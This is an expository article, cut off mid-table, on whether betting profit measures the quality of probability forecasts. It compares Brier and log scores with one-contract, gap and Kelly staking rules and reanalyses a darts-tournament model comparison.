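# Betting profit as a test of probability forecasts

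## From a probability forecast to a bet

A probability forecast assigns a number from 0 to 1 to an event that will either happen or not, such as a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. A single forecast is hard to check. If the day stays dry, the 60% may still have been right, because four in ten days with that forecast should be dry. Statisticians usually collect many forecasts and score them against what happened. In a betting test, forecasters who disagree instead bet against each other, or against a market, to see who ends up with more money. Researchers have run such tests on weather, sport and elections, and they disagree about how much the winnings prove.

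### Prices and odds

The 60% forecast implies a price for a contract that pays £1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who believes the forecast expects the contract to pay £0.60 on average, and so should be equally willing to buy or sell it at that price.

The odds-setter posts a price equal to their probability *a*, and the bettor, whose probability is *b*, chooses a side and a stake at that price. The true probability is *p*, and the outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A buyer pays *a* per contract and receives *y*, for a profit of *y* − *a*. At a price of 0.60, the buyer gains 0.40 if the event happens and loses 0.60 if it does not. The seller's profit is *a* − *y*. Over many such bets, the buyer's average profit per contract is *p* − *a*, which at the same price is a gain of 0.10 if *p* is 0.70 and a loss of 0.10 if *p* is 0.50. The bettor's probability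 *b* determines only which side the bettor takes and, under some rules, the stake, so it does not appear in that average.

Bookmakers quote the same bet as odds. Decimal odds are the total return on a winning stake of 1, including the stake, so a probability of 0.60 becomes 1/0.60, or about 1.67, and a winning stake of £60 returns £100. Fractional odds are the profit divided by the stake, here 40/60, which a British bookmaker would write as 4/6. A betting guide in The Independent converts odds of 5/6 back to a probability. The bettor risks £6 to win £5, so the implied probability is 6/11, or about 54.5%.

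If the implied probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to exactly 1, the odds are fair, meaning that the odds-setter takes no cut. Bookmakers do take a cut. If one offers 1.60 on a tennis player and 2.40 on the opponent, the implied probabilities are 0.625 and 0.417, which sum to 1.042. The excess of about 4% is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each probability by the total gives 0.60 and 0.40. The economist Karl Whelan notes in *Calculating the Bookmaker’s Profit Margin* that this method assumes the same margin on every outcome. If the margin is larger on the less likely player, the method overestimates that player's probability. Backing the 60% favourite at 1.60 returns 0.96 on average for every 1 staked, so a bettor whose forecast is exactly right still loses 4% on average. On an exchange, where traders bet with each other, fees and the gap between buying and selling prices have the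 same effect.

### Scores for probability forecasts

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 (0.4 squared) if the event happens and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if it does not. The score also depends on how predictable the events are. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of heads on every toss of a fair coin will always score 0.25, as Makhamra, Satynska and Weselcouch (2025) note in *Darts Analysis*, though nobody could improve on those forecasts.

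The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. With natural logarithms, the 60% forecast scores −0.51 if the event happens and −0.92 if it does not. The log score differs most from the Brier score on confident mistakes. If a forecaster gave 1% to an event that then happened, the Brier score is 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. The log score is −4.6, and it would be minus infinity if the forecast had been 0%.

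Brier (1950), writing for the US Weather Bureau, proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* because he worried that verification schemes tempted forecasters to state something other than what they believed. Statisticians now call a score proper if stating one's true belief is a best policy, and strictly proper if it is the only best policy. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes 60% expects an average score of 0.24 if she says 60%, 0.25 if she says 50%, and 0.40 if she says 100%, so she does best to say what she believes. If the score is instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, she expects 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so she does better to exaggerate. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, give this absolute error as their example of a score that is not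 proper. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

### Calibration and resolution

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given probability *x* happen in a fraction *x* of cases. For example, ten forecasts of 60% are well calibrated if six of the events happen. Brier reported a run of 85 rain forecasts that were not well calibrated, as it rained after only half of the forecasts between 80% and 100%.

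Resolution is how much outcome frequencies differ between the groups a forecaster sorts cases into. If it rains on 60% of the days a forecaster marks as risky and on 10% of the others, the forecaster has some resolution. If it rains on 30% of the days in both groups, the marking doesn't help predict rain.

Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and three people forecast the chance of rain each day. Ada says 30% every day. Ben says 60% on 40 days, 24 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 60, 6 of which are wet. Cleo gives the same forecasts as Ben, except that she says 95% when he says 60%.

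| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | −0.611 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.060 | 0.150 | −0.464 |
| Cleo | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.199 | −0.687 |

Here, calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency of 30%, called the base rate. The Brier score equals the calibration error minus the resolution, plus 0.21, which is the score for always stating the base rate.

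Ada is perfectly calibrated but of little use, because someone deciding whether to pour concrete on Tuesday could learn as much from a table of past rainfall. Brier pointed out in his original paper that a good match between forecast and frequency is not enough to show usefulness, because one also has to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

Cleo ranks ahead of Ada on the Brier score but behind her on the log score, because the log score penalizes Cleo more heavily for the 16 dry days on which she had been 95% sure of rain. All proper scores rank a forecaster who knows the true probabilities first, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that they can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. So anyone asking whether betting profit agrees with accuracy has to say which measure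 of accuracy they mean.

### The choices inside a betting test

Suppose Ada posts her 0.30 as the price of a rain contract every day. Ben buys one contract when his probability is above the price and sells one when it is below. On his 40 risky days he pays 12 in total and collects 24. On the other 60 he collects 18 and pays out 6, so he ends 24 ahead. Cleo takes the same side as Ben every day, so she also ends 24 ahead, and her overconfidence does not reduce her profit. Getting a different result for Cleo requires changing the rules, which can be done in four places.

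A forecaster's profit depends on who sets the odds. If Ben posts the prices, Ada breaks even, since his prices match the frequencies. If Cleo posts them, Ada makes 14 by selling bets on rain at 0.95, but if Ada posts them, Cleo makes 24. The forecasters could instead agree on a price between their two probabilities, or both could bet at prices set by a bookmaker or an exchange.

Stakes matter just as much. Ben's rule above was the one-contract stake, under which he and Cleo earn the same. Under a gap stake, which is proportional to the difference between the bettor's probability and the price, Ben makes 6.0 from Ada over the 100 days and Cleo makes 10.2, because Cleo buys more than twice as much on the profitable wet-looking days. A Kelly stake is the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth under the bettor's own probability. Results with Kelly stakes follow the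 log score, and Cleo would lose nearly all her money to Ada. *Sports forecasting* (Wunderlich, 2022) lists another usual rule, which sizes each stake so that every winning bet brings in the same amount.

The tester must also decide when to bet. Ada and Ben bet once a day on an event decided the next day, but an election forecast changes daily for months before there is a single result. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2024) gave each election model a virtual trader that adjusted its position as the forecast and the market price changed. In the darts study, Makhamra and colleagues placed a new bet at the start of every round of a game, although all the bets on one game depend on the same winner.

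The researcher then has to add up the results and judge them. Adding profits and compounding wealth can give different totals. For example, a bettor who gains 50% one day and loses 50% the next breaks even if the stakes were equal, but loses a quarter of the money if the whole sum was bet on both days. The researcher must also decide what counts as a win. Makhamra and colleagues credit a model with a "betting edge" if it makes a net profit at the other model's odds. Because two models can each have an edge over the other, the researchers then prefer the one with the larger profit. Judging whether that profit exceeds what luck would produce depends on how many independent outcomes settled the bets.

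### Where the test comes from, and the dispute over it

The link between winnings and the quality of information goes back to Kelly (1956), *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel carries information, but the meaning of that rate came from a theorem about coding messages. Kelly wanted an interpretation that did not involve codes. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings the results of baseball games between equally matched teams while bookmakers are still taking bets at even money. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler stakes everything each time and doubles his money with every game. If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything still maximises his expected wealth, but he will eventually go broke with probability one. Kelly found the fixed fraction of capital that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run,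 and the resulting growth rate equals Shannon's rate. A wire that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.029 bits per game, so the gambler's money doubles roughly every 34 games.

Kelly called odds "fair" only when they match the true chances, a narrower use of the word than today's. He showed that when the odds-setter takes no cut, any departure from those odds helps the gambler, who can therefore profit from the odds-setter's mistakes as well as from his own information. Kelly also noted that his rule depends on reinvesting winnings. If a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

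Meteorologists later used betting to evaluate forecasts. Hagedorn and Smith (2008), in *Communicating the value of probabilistic forecasts with weather roulette*, describe a game, first shown in 2002 at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, in which one forecasting system runs a casino and another bets in it. They used the game partly for public relations. Funding bodies that make little of "bits of information" understand an interest rate, and anyone who says "I bet I can do better than your forecast!" can be invited to play. Betting also requires forecasters to act on a stated number and pay when it is wrong. Wunderlich reports that it has become quite common in sport to publish betting returns beside statistical scores. For the American elections of November 2024, Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025), in *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds*, judged three statistical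 models by the profit of a trader who believed them, and none beat the market on the presidency.

The objection is that profit depends on the opponent as well as on the forecast. Ben's forecasts earn 24 from Ada but would earn nothing from someone who posted the same numbers as Ben. A bookmaker also has to price every outcome, while a bettor can wait for the few prices that are too generous and doesn't need accurate forecasts for the rest. Wunderlich and Memmert (2020), in *Are betting returns a useful measure of accuracy in (sports) forecasting?*, used a simulation and data from three sports to show that a model no more accurate than the bookmaker's can make money, by luck or systematically. They concluded that returns measure profitability and should not be used as a measure of accuracy.

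Gelman (2025), a statistician who had worked on one of the three models, was more welcoming in a blog post on the 2024 election test. He thought it sensible, where a market exists, to ask what a forecast adds to the market price. But he was fairly sure that his team's model would have done better if they had adopted a colleague's more elaborate version, and he counted the whole contest as a sample of one, even though it included months of daily prices.

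## How the size of the stake decides what profit rewards

Suppose that the true probability of rain *p* is 0.60 on one of the days when Ben forecasts 60% and Cleo forecasts 95%. Instead of betting against Ada, both now bet at an outside market's price *m* of 0.50, which doesn't depend on their forecasts, and the market takes no cut. Ben's forecast is exactly right and Cleo's is far too confident. The expected Brier score is 0.24 for Ben, 0.25 for the market price and 0.3625 for Cleo, so she would have done better to copy the market. Whether their winnings rank them in the same order depends on how much each of them stakes.

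### One contract per bet

Under the one-contract stake, Ben and Cleo both buy, and each has an expected profit of *p* − *m*, or 0.10. Anyone who forecast 51% would also buy and have the same expected profit.

Stating the true probability *p* maximizes expected profit here, because it always puts the bettor on the profitable side of the price. Any other number on that side does equally well, so one-contract profit is a proper score but not a strictly proper one. A forecaster who is less accurate than the market can also make money, as Cleo does. Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, prove that a trader can do this systematically by training a model so that its errors are only weakly correlated with the market's.

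### Stakes proportional to the gap

An obvious fix is to stake more when the forecast is further from the price. Under the gap stake, the bettor buys *b* − *m* contracts, or sells if that number is negative, and the expected profit is (*b* − *m*)(*p* − *m*). Ben buys 0.10 of a contract, with an expected profit of 0.01, and Cleo buys 0.45, with an expected profit of 0.045.

This is worse than a tie, because Cleo now earns four and a half times as much as Ben for a much poorer forecast. As long as *p* is above the price, expected profit rises linearly with *b*, so a forecast of 100% maximizes it. Gap-stake profit is therefore not a proper score.

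The trouble is that Cleo gets all her contracts at 0.50. Suppose instead that the price rose steadily as she bought, until it reached her own forecast. She would pay 0.725 on average for contracts worth 0.60 and lose about 0.056. Ben would pay 0.55 on average and gain 0.005. The rising price adds half the squared gap to the bettor's cost, and with that charge the result is exactly half of the improvement in Brier score over the market:

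(*y* − *m*)² − (*y* − *b*)² = 2(*b* − *m*)(*y* − *m*) − (*b* − *m*)²

The left side is the market's Brier score minus the bettor's. The right side is twice the gap-stake profit minus the squared gap. Its expected value is 0.01 for Ben and −0.1125 for Cleo.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, splits the Brier score in the same way, with a historical frequency in place of the market price. He suggests thinking of the squared departures from that frequency as the stake and the remaining term as the payoff. The same algebra gives how far to back a model, as a factor that multiplies all its departures from the baseline. For Cleo the factor is 0.045/0.2025, or 0.22, which reduces her 95% forecast to 60%.

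### Kelly stakes

If a bettor with £1 stakes a fraction *f* on rain at price *m*, she ends with 1 + *f*(1 − *m*)/*m* if it rains and 1 − *f* if it does not. The Kelly stake is the value of *f* that maximises her expected log wealth,

*b* log(1 + *f*(1 − *m*)/*m*) + (1 − *b*) log(1 − *f*)

and setting the derivative to zero gives *f* = (*b* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) when *b* is above *m*. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, give the formula in this form. When *b* is below *m*, the bettor stakes (*m* − *b*)/*m* on the event not happening. Ben stakes 20% of his money and Cleo stakes 90% of hers.

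With that stake, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by *b*/*m* if the event happens and by (1 − *b*)/(1 − *m*) if it does not. This follows from Kelly's finding, which Beuoy (2026) recalls in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, that at fair odds the best plan is to spread the whole bankroll over the outcomes in proportion to one's own probabilities, whatever those odds are. Ben puts 60p on rain and 40p on no rain. At 0.50 each, he gets 1.2 rain contracts and 0.8 no-rain contracts. Together, 0.8 of each kind pays 80p whether or not it rains, so he could get the same result by keeping 80p and betting 20p on rain.

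The logarithm of the bettor's multiplier is log *b* − log *m* if the event happens and log(1 − *b*) − log(1 − *m*) if it does not. On every bet, whatever *p* is, this equals the bettor's log score minus the market's. Over a series of bets, the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth is the sum of these differences. The log score is strictly proper and the market's score does not depend on the bettor's forecast, so Kelly log growth is strictly proper too.

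Ben's expected log growth is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or +0.020 per bet. Cleo's is 0.6 log 1.9 + 0.4 log 0.1, or −0.536. If it rains on six of ten such days, Ben turns £100 into £122 and Cleo turns it into 47p. Forecasting 95% when the true probability is 60% lowers Cleo's expected log growth by 0.556 per bet. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on ways of combining forecasts, notes that this loss of growth equals the forecast's excess log loss.

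According to *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark of long-run betting decisions, a bettor's model must be closer to the truth than the probabilities implied by the market odds for her to make money. Distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *p* log(*p*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*)). In the example, a bettor's money grows if she forecasts anything from just above 50% to about 69%. Above that it shrinks, even though she always bets on the underpriced side.

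Near even odds, the log and Brier scores agree closely. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) treats even-money bets on events whose true probability is 0.5 + δ, where the edge δ is small. Staking a fraction *a* of wealth gives a growth rate of 2*a*δ − *a*²/2, and a Kelly bettor sets *a* at twice her estimate of the edge. If the true edge is 0.10 and she estimates it correctly, she stakes 0.20 of her wealth, which grows at 0.02 per bet, twice Ben's improvement in Brier score over the market. If she estimates the same edge at 0.20, she stakes 0.40 and her wealth does not grow.

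The link with the log score also holds for events with more than two outcomes, where the Brier score can disagree with betting in another way. In MacKay's example of a football match between Brazil and Ghana, one entrant gives Brazil a 50% chance of winning, 30% of drawing and 20% of losing. Another gives 55%, 45% and 0. If Brazil wins, the first entrant gets the better Brier score because it spread the remaining probability more evenly over the other two results. A Kelly bettor's wealth at fair odds depends only on the probability given to the actual result, so the second entrant makes more money. If Brazil had lost, the second entrant would have been bankrupt, having given that result no chance.

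The Kelly result applies to the logarithm of wealth and fails if the tester measures wealth in pounds. Cleo's *expected* wealth after one bet is £1.18 for each £1, while Ben's is only £1.04. If she starts with £100, her expected wealth after ten bets is £523, although she has only about a one in six chance of ending ahead. The average is that high because there is a 0.6% chance of ten wet days in a row, which would leave her with about £61,300.

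A tester who starts every bet with a fresh £1, computes Kelly stakes from it and adds up the profits will rank Cleo above Ben. With a constant bankroll, the Kelly stake buys (*b* − *m*)/(*m*(1 − *m*)) contracts, which is the gap stake times a number that depends only on the price, so it has the same fault as the gap stake. Anyone reading a table of "returns with Kelly stakes" therefore needs to know whether the winnings were reinvested.

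### Matching the stake to the measure

One-contract profit and Kelly log growth are proper because the tester judges the bettor on the same measure that her stake is chosen to maximise, given her stated probability. If she states the true probability *p*, she gets the stake that does best on that measure on average, and stating anything else cannot get her a better one. The one-contract bettor maximises expected money, within a limit of one contract, and is judged in money. The Kelly bettor maximises expected log wealth and is judged on log wealth. Gap-stake profit is not proper because the bettor is judged in money but her stake does not maximise expected money, which would require buying as much as she could.

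Economists describe such measures with a utility function, which states how much a given gain or loss is worth to someone. In *Scoring Rules, Entropy, and Imprecise Probabilities*, Nau, Jose and Winkler (2007) consider a bettor who maximises expected utility against an opponent who will trade any amount at fixed prices. They assume her utility function belongs to a standard family that includes the logarithm, the exponential and the square root, and prove that her utility in each outcome equals a score from a known family of scoring rules, with the opponent's prices as the baseline. For logarithmic utility the score is log(*b*/*m*), as above, and other attitudes to risk give other scores.

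At a price of 0.50, gap staking also follows from one member of the family, which values a gain of *x* at *x* − *x*²/2 and so penalizes large swings in either direction. A bettor with this utility chooses stakes proportional to the gap, and her expected utility is twice her improvement in Brier score over the market. That expected utility is 0.02 for Ben and −0.225 for Cleo. Gap staking is therefore sensible for a cautious bettor at even odds, and it rewards exaggeration only if the tester scores her by profit instead of by this utility.

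Statisticians usually fit a probability model by maximum likelihood, choosing the version that gave the highest probability to the past data. The economist David Johnstone points out in *Economic interpretation of probabilities estimated by maximum likelihood or score* (2011) that this version would also have earned the most on those data for a bettor with logarithmic utility. Someone with more or less appetite for risk might have preferred bolder or more timid probabilities. In *Log-optimal economic evaluation of probability forecasts* (2012), he considers an investor who holds many bets at once. The economic value of a forecast then depends on the investor's other bets, and it is higher if the forecast is right when the investor's other forecasts are wrong. This favours original forecasters over those who copy others. Johnstone, Jones and colleagues build a scoring rule on bets of this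 kind in *Scoring Probability Forecasts by a User's Bets Against a Market Consensus* (2021).

A proper score stops being proper when there is a prize for coming first, because contestants may then improve their chances by misreporting their probabilities. MacKay's department at the University of York runs forecasting tournaments for football championships. In the first, in 2010, he was leading with a few games to go and switched to more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated, to protect his lead. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the head of department, in second place, had been submitting all along. A contestant further back would instead have an incentive to gamble on extreme forecasts. MacKay's remedy is to collect all the forecasts before the first match. Betting contests won by final wealth have the same weakness if entrants can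 adjust their forecasts or stakes along the way.

### Fractional Kelly and minimum returns

Few people bet the full Kelly stake. *Online Learning in Betting Markets* (2024) notes that some critics have called it too aggressive and others too cautious. MacKay calls it quite risky in practice, because the expected gain falls quickly for a bettor who has overestimated her edge. Bettors usually respond by staking a fixed share of the Kelly stake, such as a half or a quarter, which is called fractional Kelly. *KellyBench* recounts that Bill Benter, a professional gambler who used Kelly staking on a large scale, did this to guard against errors in his estimates. He also had to limit his bets because they moved the odds.

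At a fixed price, staking a share *s* of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full Kelly amount on the probability *sb* + (1 − *s*)*m*, a blend of the forecast *b* and the market price *m*. At half Kelly, Cleo bets as though she believed 72.5%. Her log growth is therefore the difference in log score between the blend and the market, so it doesn't directly score the forecast she published. The table gives the expected log growth per bet at a price of 0.50 and the forecast that would have produced the fastest growth.

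| Share of Kelly stake | Ben (60%) | Cleo (95%) | Fastest-growing forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +0.020 | −0.536 | 60% |
| Half | +0.015 | −0.016 | 70% |
| Quarter | +0.009 | +0.020 | 90% |

Betting a fraction of the Kelly stake is attractive to a bettor, because at half Kelly Ben keeps three quarters of his growth and Cleo avoids nearly all of her losses. In a test of forecasts, though, the smaller stake is a problem, because at quarter Kelly Cleo wins despite being overconfident. Her gap is four and a half times too wide, so betting a quarter of the Kelly stake almost corrects it, while Ben needed no correction and ends up betting too little. As the fraction shrinks further, the ranking approaches the one the gap stake gives. If a forecaster would really use the blend, it makes sense to score it, but the result then measures the blend rather than the original forecast.

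Many bettors also refuse any bet whose expected return, by their own forecast, is below some minimum. On a contract priced at 0.50, Ben expects a return of 0.60/0.50 − 1, or 20%, and Cleo expects 90%. If the minimum is 10%, both buy and they tie as before. If it is 25%, only Cleo buys, and she makes 0.10 per contract while Ben makes nothing. Ben could make the same profit by reporting 62.5% instead of 60%, so one-contract profit is no longer proper once there is a minimum.

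The minimum expected return also treats long shots and favourites differently. A forecast of 6% against a price of 5% gives an expected return of 20% on a gap of one percentage point, while a forecast of 95% against a price of 90% gives under 6% on a gap of five points. A 10% minimum therefore allows the bet on the long shot but excludes the bet on the favourite. A minimum is useful because small gaps are often noise and a real bookmaker's margin would cancel them out. But the bets that remain are those on which the forecaster disagrees most with the market, relative to the price, and these include the forecaster's worst mistakes.

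### The prices on offer

At a price of 0.50, Ben and Cleo take the same side, so they earn the same profit on a single contract. At 0.80, Cleo buys and Ben sells, and on average she loses 0.20 and he gains 0.20. They take opposite sides at every price between 0.60 and 0.95, and the same side at every other price.

Suppose then that the tester offers prices spread evenly from 0 to 1, with one contract at each. The bettor buys at prices below *b*, and those profits add up to *yb* − *b*²/2. She sells at prices above *b*, for (1 − *b*²)/2 − *y*(1 − *b*). Since *y* is 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and the sum simplifies to

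average one-contract profit = ½ − (*y* − *b*)²

which is ½ minus the Brier score. Ben's expected average is 0.26. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25, and Cleo gets 0.1375. The crudest staking rule thus recovers the Brier score exactly, and becomes strictly proper, if the prices cover the whole scale evenly.

Other mixtures of prices give other scores. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a method of comparing forecasters that includes all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions as special cases. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, illustrates the idea with a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella. She loses 1 if she carries it in the rain, 2 if she carries it on a dry day, and 4 if she is caught in the rain without it. She should take it when her probability of rain is above 2/5.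 Apart from the losses she cannot avoid, her choice is the same as whether to buy a rain contract at 0.40, but with larger stakes.

Someone using a forecast does not know in advance which prices she will face, so its value to her is its average performance over the possible prices, weighted by how likely each price is and how much is at stake. Equal weight at every price *q* gives the Brier score, and a weight of 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)) gives the log score. The log score's weight is 4 at a price of 0.50 and about 101 at a price of 0.01, so the score depends far more on telling 1% from 2% than on telling 50% from 51%. A Kelly bettor's log growth equals what she would earn from single contracts at every price between the market price *m* and her own probability *b*, with the log score's weights.

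Levinstein doubts that either set of weights suits most real decisions. A 1% chance that his house will burn down calls for different insurance than a 0.01% chance, but a one-in-a-million chance calls for the same insurance as a one-in-ten-million chance. The log score's weight nevertheless keeps rising as the probability approaches zero.

In a betting test, the prices on offer determine how much weight each part of the probability scale gets. A tester whose contracts all trade between 0.40 and 0.60 cannot learn whether a forecaster's 90% should have been 99%. Real market prices tend to be near the true probability, so the test mostly measures whether the forecaster is on the right side of a price that is already a fairly good estimate.

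One way round this is to plot the result at every price. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) do so in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* with a Murphy diagram, a chart they named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. For each price θ between 0 and 1, it shows the forecaster's average loss compared with someone who knew the outcome. The loss is θ if the forecaster buys and the event does not happen, and 1 − θ if the forecaster does not buy and the event happens. The area under the curve is half the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weight given to each price.

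Ada says 30% every day, and her profit curve crosses Cleo's at a price of 0.60. If each trades one contract a day for the 100 days at a constant market price of 0.50, Cleo makes 28 and Ada makes 20. At a constant price of 0.80, Ada makes 50 and Cleo makes 34. Cleo can therefore beat Ada on the Brier score but lose to her on the log score, which puts more weight on the high prices at which Cleo's 95% forecasts lose money.

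Two forecasters' loss curves often cross. Ehm and colleagues drew the curves for ten artificial forecasters, which two other researchers had invented to resemble entrants in a public forecasting survey. Each forecaster gave probabilities for 21 events. Only three of the 45 possible pairs had one forecaster who did at least as well as the other at every price. One forecaster had the lowest loss over a wide range of prices, but four others each had the lowest loss outright at some prices.

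They also compared two sets of forecasts of American recessions over 186 quarters. One came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the other from a statistical model that used only the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. The professionals had the lower average loss at every price, so the model would not come out ahead on this record under any proper score. But the confidence bands excluded a tie only at low prices. Part of the professionals' advantage came from news that arrived during the quarter, which the model did not receive.

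## One model sets the odds and another bets

In the simplest betting test, one forecaster posts a price and another bets at it. *Bayesian logistic betting strategy against probability forecasting* (2012) describes the general game, in which an agency announces a probability of rain every day and sells tickets at that price, each paying 1 if it rains. A player called Skeptic starts with a capital of 1 and decides how many tickets to buy. Skeptic will struggle to make money if the probabilities are good, so the growth of Skeptic's capital measures how bad they are. To compare two forecasters, the tester bases Skeptic's purchases on the second forecaster's probabilities.

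### The darts tournament

Makhamra and colleagues did this with a simplified darts tournament run by the mathematics department at Roanoke College in Virginia. Each player threw three darts in a round, and the first to pass 271 points won. Between 6 February and 2 May 2025, 45 students and staff entered the scores of 1,131 games on a website. The researchers fitted five models to the games played before 1 April. Each model then forecast the winner at the start of every round of the remaining 362 games, which gave 2,465 forecasts per model.

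The null model ignores who is playing. It gives each player a 50% chance when the scores are level and adds half a percentage point for every point of lead, so a player leading 75 to 45 has a 65% chance of winning. Logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, uses the scores and a fitted strength for each player. The basic simulation draws throws at random from each player's record and plays out the rest of the game 1,000 times. The adjusted simulation also plays out 1,000 games, but it first estimates how accurate each player had become by 1 April, and it assumes that everyone aims at the 19 or the 20.

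The fifth model extends the Massey method, which rates sports teams so that the difference between two teams' ratings is as close as possible to 1 when the first team wins and −1 when it loses. In the score-dependent version, each player has one rating that matters most at the start of a game and another that matters more as the player nears 271. The researchers chose the ratings by least squares, which amounts to minimising the Brier score on the training games.

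The Massey model also had the best Brier score on the later games, at 0.1807. The basic simulation scored 0.1849, the adjusted simulation 0.1857 and the null model, which ignores who is playing, 0.1902. Logistic regression came last with 0.1980. Makhamra and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, meaning that it fitted chance patterns in the training games. In one later game it kept favouring a player who trailed throughout, perhaps because the opponent had won only one of eight training games.

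### The betting rule

The researchers then had the models bet against each other. At the start of each round, one model's probability *a* sets the price, and the other model, with probability *b*, bets a gap stake. The researchers list the payouts case by case, but a single formula covers them all:

profit of the bettor = (*b* − *a*)(*y* − *a*)

In their worked example, the models forecast that Alice will beat Bob in a game. Bob wins 275 to 250, so *y* is 0 for both bets.

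| Score, Alice to Bob | *a* | *b* | Second model bets at *a* | First model bets at *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.0275 | +0.0300 |
| 100 to 120 | 0.52 | 0.40 | +0.0624 | −0.0480 |
| Total | | | +0.0349 | −0.0180 |

The second model loses a little by backing Alice at the start and wins more by betting against her in the next round. The researchers call the second model superior because it profits at the first model's odds, while the first model loses money at the second model's odds.

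### Two identities

Makhamra and colleagues play every pair of models in both directions, and they write that it is possible for neither model to profit at the other's odds. But the two profits on any one bet add up to

(*b* − *a*)(*y* − *a*) + (*a* − *b*)(*y* − *b*) = (*b* − *a*)²

The two profits add up to the squared gap between the forecasts, whatever the outcome *y*, so at least one model must profit whenever the forecasts differ. In the example, the profits of 0.0349 and −0.0180 add up to 0.0169, which is 0.05² + 0.12².

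When each model bets at the other's odds, both profit on average if the true probability lies between their forecasts. Suppose one model forecasts 30%, the other forecasts 60%, and the true probability is 45%. A contract that pays 1 if the event happens is then worth 0.45 on average. The higher forecaster buys it at 0.30, and the lower forecaster sells it at 0.60.

Subtracting the profits instead of adding them gives

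(*b* − *a*)(*y* − *a*) − (*a* − *b*)(*y* − *b*) = (*y* − *a*)² − (*y* − *b*)²

which is the first model's Brier score on that bet minus the second's. In the example both sides are 0.0529. Combining the two identities and adding up over *n* bets gives the profit in one direction:

profit of the bettor = ½ × squared disagreement + ½ × *n* × (odds-setter's Brier score − bettor's Brier score)

One part of the bettor's profit comes from being more accurate than the odds-setter, and the other comes from disagreeing with the odds-setter, whether or not the bettor is right. Cleo, the overconfident rain forecaster, made 10.2 from Ada with gap stakes. If Cleo had set the odds, Ada would have made 9.1 from her. The difference, 1.1, is Cleo's small total advantage in Brier score over the 100 days, and the sum, 19.3, is their total squared disagreement. Cleo's profit is half the difference plus half the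 sum, so she earned 0.55 by being more accurate and 9.65 by disagreeing with Ada.

A bettor whose Brier score is at least as good as the odds-setter's is therefore certain to profit under this rule, provided their forecasts differ. Other staking rules don't guarantee a profit. Suppose the price is 0.50 on ten events. On nine of them, the true probability is 0.40 and the bettor forecasts 0.51. On the tenth, the true probability and her forecast are both 0.90. Her expected Brier score is better overall, but if she bets one contract on each event, she has an expected total loss of 0.90 on the nine and an expected gain of only 0.40 on the tenth. With gap stakes, she bets very little on the nine and has an expected overall profit of about 0.15.

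*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) identifies, for each strictly proper score, a betting strategy that has a positive expected profit whenever the bettor's expected score is at least as good as the market's. Any essentially different strategy has an expected profit of zero or less in at least one such case.

### The published profits

The study's results agree with the identities. The Massey model made 42.72 at logistic regression's odds, and logistic regression made 0.12 at the Massey model's odds, a difference of 42.60. The difference calculated from the Brier scores is 2,465 × (0.1980 − 0.1807), or about 42.6. For all ten pairs of models, the published and calculated differences agree to within 0.25, the most that rounding the scores to four decimal places could cause. The differences also add up across models. The Massey model beat the null model by 23.60 and the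 null model beat logistic regression by 19.00, which sum to the same 42.60.

The two-way betting comparison is therefore the Brier comparison multiplied by the number of bets. Makhamra and colleagues report that the Massey model came first and logistic regression last under both methods, but these rules guarantee that the two rankings match, so the betting adds no evidence to the Brier scores. They were also surprised that the basic simulation beat the adjusted one by 1.92 in the betting game, but this margin is the 0.0008 difference between their Brier scores multiplied by the 2,465 bets.

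The one-way profits do contain new information. The table shows each bettor's profit (columns) at the odds set by each other model (rows). The models are ordered by Brier score, best first.

| Odds set by | Massey | Basic sim. | Adjusted sim. | Null | Logistic | Total paid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massey | – | 5.8 | 19.3 | −4.4 | 0.1 | 20.8 |
| Basic simulation | 16.2 | – | 8.9 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
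| Adjusted simulation | 31.6 | 10.8 | – | 31.8 | 31.8 | 106.1 |
| Null | 19.2 | 26.2 | 43.1 | – | 27.9 | 116.4 |
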